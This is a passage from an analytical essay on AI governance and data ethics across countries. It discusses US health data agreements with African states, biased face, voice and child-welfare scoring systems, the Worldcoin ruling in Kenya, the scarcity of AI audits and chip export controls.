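Zambia's bargaining position may explain the difference. The country is Africa's second-largest copper producer, and *Zambia agrees health deal with US after resolving dispute* (Motsoeneng, 2026) notes that it got better terms than its neighbours and still has a minerals deal to settle with Washington. The health minister, Roma Chilengi, said that even the original draft of the health agreement had not mentioned minerals or any other memorandum. But Human Rights Watch's *Human Rights Assessment of the 2025-2026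 US Bilateral Health Agreements* (2026) describes a leaked draft that made the whole agreement depend on a separate American proposal, reportedly about minerals and other sectors. Two countries are too few to establish that copper made the difference, especially as Zimbabwe has had poor relations with the United States for decades. However, both countries made the same ethical argument, so its quality can't explain why their results differed.

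### Systems that fit badly

Many systems work worse when they are moved to a new place unchanged. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes three academic studies of commercial face and voice services in India. The researchers adapted a well-known American test that compared the error rates of face-analysis software across sexes and skin tones. Services that did well on Western test data did much worse on Indian faces and voices. One study also found that poor labels in the test data can distort an audit's results, so it is less certain how large the gap is than that it exists.

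Indians and Americans both want software that recognizes them, so when it fails to recognize Indians, the cause need not be a disagreement about ethics. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* attributes such failures to training data from Western settings, which leaves out local conditions and practices. Better data and local testing would help more than new principles.

A government in Latin America developed a child-welfare system with an academic centre on another continent. The system scores 3.9 million children using 280 variables, and each month it gives local offices a list of children who may need protection. The designers wanted to predict violations of children's rights, but the system predicts whether a child will enter a programme that separates children from their families. They chose this target because their model could predict it best, although many abused children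 never enter such a programme.

The designers reported a score of 0.94, which is easy to misread as 94 percent accuracy. It is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen child who was separated above a randomly chosen child who was not. In practice, the system flags the 5 percent of children with the highest scores, and at that threshold it finds 73 percent of those whom the state goes on to separate. About 3 children in 1,000 are in that group, so for 100,000 children the figures would be roughly:

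- children whom the state separates: 300
- children whom the system flags: 5,000
- separated children whom it flags: 0.73 × 300 = 219
- separated children whom it misses: 81
- flagged children whom the state does not separate: 5,000 − 219 = 4,781

Some of those 4,781 children may still need help, but a social worker who treats the score as 94 percent accurate will trust it far too much.

The designers also left out whether a child was Indigenous. Indigenous children still received higher risk scores than others, and the omission only made the difference harder to monitor. Galdon Clavell and Magaard recommended recording Indigenous status for evaluation only, which is closer to New York's approach to hiring software than to the French rule on staff surveys. A country that bans recording ethnicity needs another way to detect this kind of bias.

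It isn't clear that the foreign partner was responsible for any of this. The model used the country's own administrative records, and a local team could have made the same choices. Robot Laura, a system that predicts which patients in Brazilian hospitals will deteriorate, let each hospital's doctors set alert thresholds, but the system still underestimated risk most often for younger women.

### Weaker protection than at home

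Human Rights Watch compared the texts of seven of the American health agreements. Liberia and Mozambique, which have no comprehensive data protection law, promised to give the United States "any data" it requests to check that its money does not pay for abortion as a method of family planning. Neither agreement includes explicit privacy safeguards for this data, and a patient in Liberia may never learn that someone has seen their records. Hospitals in the United States can also show patients' records to federal auditors without consent, but patients there can usually ask for a list of such disclosures and complain to an office that can fine the hospital.

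These checks also carry an American moral norm abroad. Mozambique allows abortion in the first 12 weeks of pregnancy, and Human Rights Watch fears that administrators will stop providing lawful abortions to avoid losing aid. This is a prediction, not a documented case, but if it comes true, it will be a fairly clear example of ethical imperialism.

Uganda obtained better terms. Its agreement requires data activities to comply with Ugandan data protection law and allows funding cuts only as a last resort, after a joint review. But deferring to local law protects patients more from the US government than from their own. Uganda punishes same-sex conduct with life imprisonment, so a gay man with HIV may fear Ugandan officials more than American ones.

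Worldcoin's iris scanning in Kenya was a different kind of failure. Kenya's GDPR-style law gave people much the same protection on paper as in Germany, where one of the companies behind the project is based, but they did not get it in practice. In *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation* (2025), the High Court of Kenya faulted the companies over consent and risk assessment, and for sending biometric data abroad without showing that they were authorized to. Operators often accepted the terms on users' behalf. The companies also kept going after the regulator told them in June 2022 to restrict their processing. More than 350,000 Kenyans registered within a week of the project's launch, according to CIPIT's *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination*.

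Each person received cryptocurrency worth about $50 for an iris scan. The judge held that the consent was not free, partly because the reward could pressure poor people into agreeing. The court also found the explanations vague, and people can't judge whether $50 is enough without knowing what they are giving up. This weakens the objection that the ruling is paternalistic because someone who needs $50 might sensibly accept the offer. The same offer also puts more pressure on a street trader in Nairobi than on an office worker in Munich, so an identical consent procedure can protect the trader less.

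Kenya suspended the project in August 2023, more than a year before the home country's regulator, in Bavaria, ordered changes to how the company deleted iris data. The Kenyan judge gave the companies seven days to destroy the scans, and Kenya's regulator later confirmed that they were gone, according to RegTech Africa's *Worldcoin deletes Kenyans’ biometric data after court ruling*. But the judgment came almost three years after the regulator's instruction.

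### Who checks

A strict local standard may have little effect if nobody can find out whether companies and governments follow it. In a July 2026 paper, Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 published audits and assessments of deployed AI in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia over ten years. They found no full audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Yet researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

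The paper comes from Eticas, which sells audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of auditors. They recommend that funders require independent evaluation, which would bring their profession more work. The count also depends on definitions. A Chilean university has published summaries of more than a dozen assessments, and Eticas has done 13 light assessments in Africa and Asia, so counting each of these separately would take the total past 20. Still, even several times that number would be small for regions that contain most of the world's people. The institutions that commissioned two of Eticas's own audits, including the one of the child-welfare system, never released the reports.

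Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the problem is a lack of funding rather than capacity, because auditors will appear once someone pays for them. Their own work only partly supports this, since it shows that a development bank can hire a European organization to audit a system in Latin America, but not that local auditors would be available. Rich places have gaps too. Fewer than 5 percent of the employers covered by New York City's hiring law published an audit, according to research they cite.

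A standard that nobody audits can still be useful if people can enforce it in court. In Kenya, five civil-society organizations brought the Worldcoin case, and the judge let them proceed although the country's data protection law reserves its complaints procedure for people whose data is at stake. In Buenos Aires, campaigners challenged a facial recognition system that the city could legally use only to find fugitives. Court-appointed experts found that officials had used it to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list. By contrast, Amnesty International could not complete an audit of a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana because it was denied access. For a country with few specialists, a right to inspect systems may be more useful than additional principles.

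### Access and bargaining power

Recipients often have to weigh protection against something they urgently need. Kenya signed its health agreement on 4 December 2025, the first African country to do so. One judge soon suspended the parts that involved sharing health data, and on 19 December another suspended the whole agreement, according to JURIST's *Kenya dispatch* (2025). The Court of Appeal lifted the second order in May 2026 and gave its reasons in October. It reasoned that stopping the programme could cause irreversible harm, because people who rely on it for HIV, tuberculosis or malaria treatment could die. The government put the number of people at risk at 1.4 million, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). The court did not decide whether the data sharing is lawful.

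A leak of medical data is irreversible too. You and colleagues quote a cybersecurity expert who says a bank can reset a stolen password but nobody can reset an HIV status. Death is worse, so the court's decision is easy to defend, but the agreement, not medicine, forced the choice between treatment and privacy. The first judge's order tried to separate the two. The funding might have stopped under that order, because the magazine *African Business*, which You and colleagues cite, found that American payments depended on the data crossing the border.

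*US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that the US envoy, Carla Benini, says the patient data is anonymised, and that the privacy case continues. Good anonymisation would reduce the danger to individual patients, but it would not resolve the complaint that Kenyans supply the data while Americans decide who benefits from it.

Kenya has kept its treatment programme, though it is uncertain how well its data will be protected. Zimbabwe kept control of its data and lost the aid. A patient in Harare who needs HIV medicine every day might reasonably prefer Kenya's deal. Officials who refuse bad terms are exercising real community authority, but they seldom go without treatment themselves.

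Weaker countries might do better by bargaining together. In the Pandemic Agreement of 2025, members of the World Health Organization planned a common system in which countries would share samples of dangerous pathogens and receive fair access to the resulting vaccines and treatments. They were still negotiating the details in June 2026. Human Rights Watch warns that the American agreements could undermine those talks, since a country that has already promised its samples has less to bargain with. In this case, a common standard would strengthen local authority, because no government would have to negotiate alone with a large donor.

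Private gifts involve a similar trade-off. In May 2026, Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership to support health, education and economic programmes in poorer countries with grants, technical help and credits for using Anthropic's models. Galdon Clavell and Magaard welcome the services this will pay for, but warn that many programmes will depend on one company's model and may struggle when the subsidy ends. They suggest funding evaluation tools that work with any supplier's model. They also want to make audits a condition of funding, which would apply the same kind of pressure as the American data clauses, though an audit at least benefits the people the system affects.

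### Barriers that rest on security

One way to tell an ethical barrier from a security barrier is to ask what the recipient would have to change to remove it. OpenAI got back into Italy by changing how it treated people's data. But a US rule that came into force on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Even if a data centre in Malaysia adopted every American privacy standard and rented its chips to a Chinese company for cancer research, it would still need the licence if it supplied enough computing power. The rule depends on who the customer is, regardless of how anyone's data is treated.

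Export controls can serve ethical aims as well. In 2019, the United States restricted exports to several Chinese surveillance companies over abuses against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. A government may also have mixed motives, or describe an economic aim as a moral one, so the official reason for a barrier does not establish whether its purpose is ethical or economic. The test shows more clearly than the official reason which barriers would remain if everyone agreed on ethics.

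| Case | Main source of the problem | Would ethical agreement remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Siri AI in the EU | Competition law | Probably not |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Privacy and the protection of children | Largely |
| Abortion checks in health agreements | A moral disagreement | Largely |
| Data and specimen clauses | Unequal power and who benefits | Partly |
| Face and voice services in India | Training data and testing | No |
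| Worldcoin in Kenya | Failure to follow the law | No |
| AI chips for Chinese companies | Security and industrial policy | No |

These cases are not a random sample, so they cannot show what share of all fragmentation has ethical causes. They do suggest that much of it would remain even if places shared the same ethical principles. The companies behind Worldcoin, for example, broke a consent law much like the EU's. The OECD and WTO's estimates cannot show the share either, because their model treats a transfer ban that protects patients the same as one that protects a local industry.

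The answer for the health agreements depends on how much "ethics" includes. If American and African officials agreed only that patients deserve privacy, they could anonymise the records and still disagree about who gets the vaccines. If they also agreed on a fair way to share the benefits of research, the clauses that Zambia rejected would serve little purpose, but the United States would have to give up an advantage it can now get by threatening to withdraw aid.
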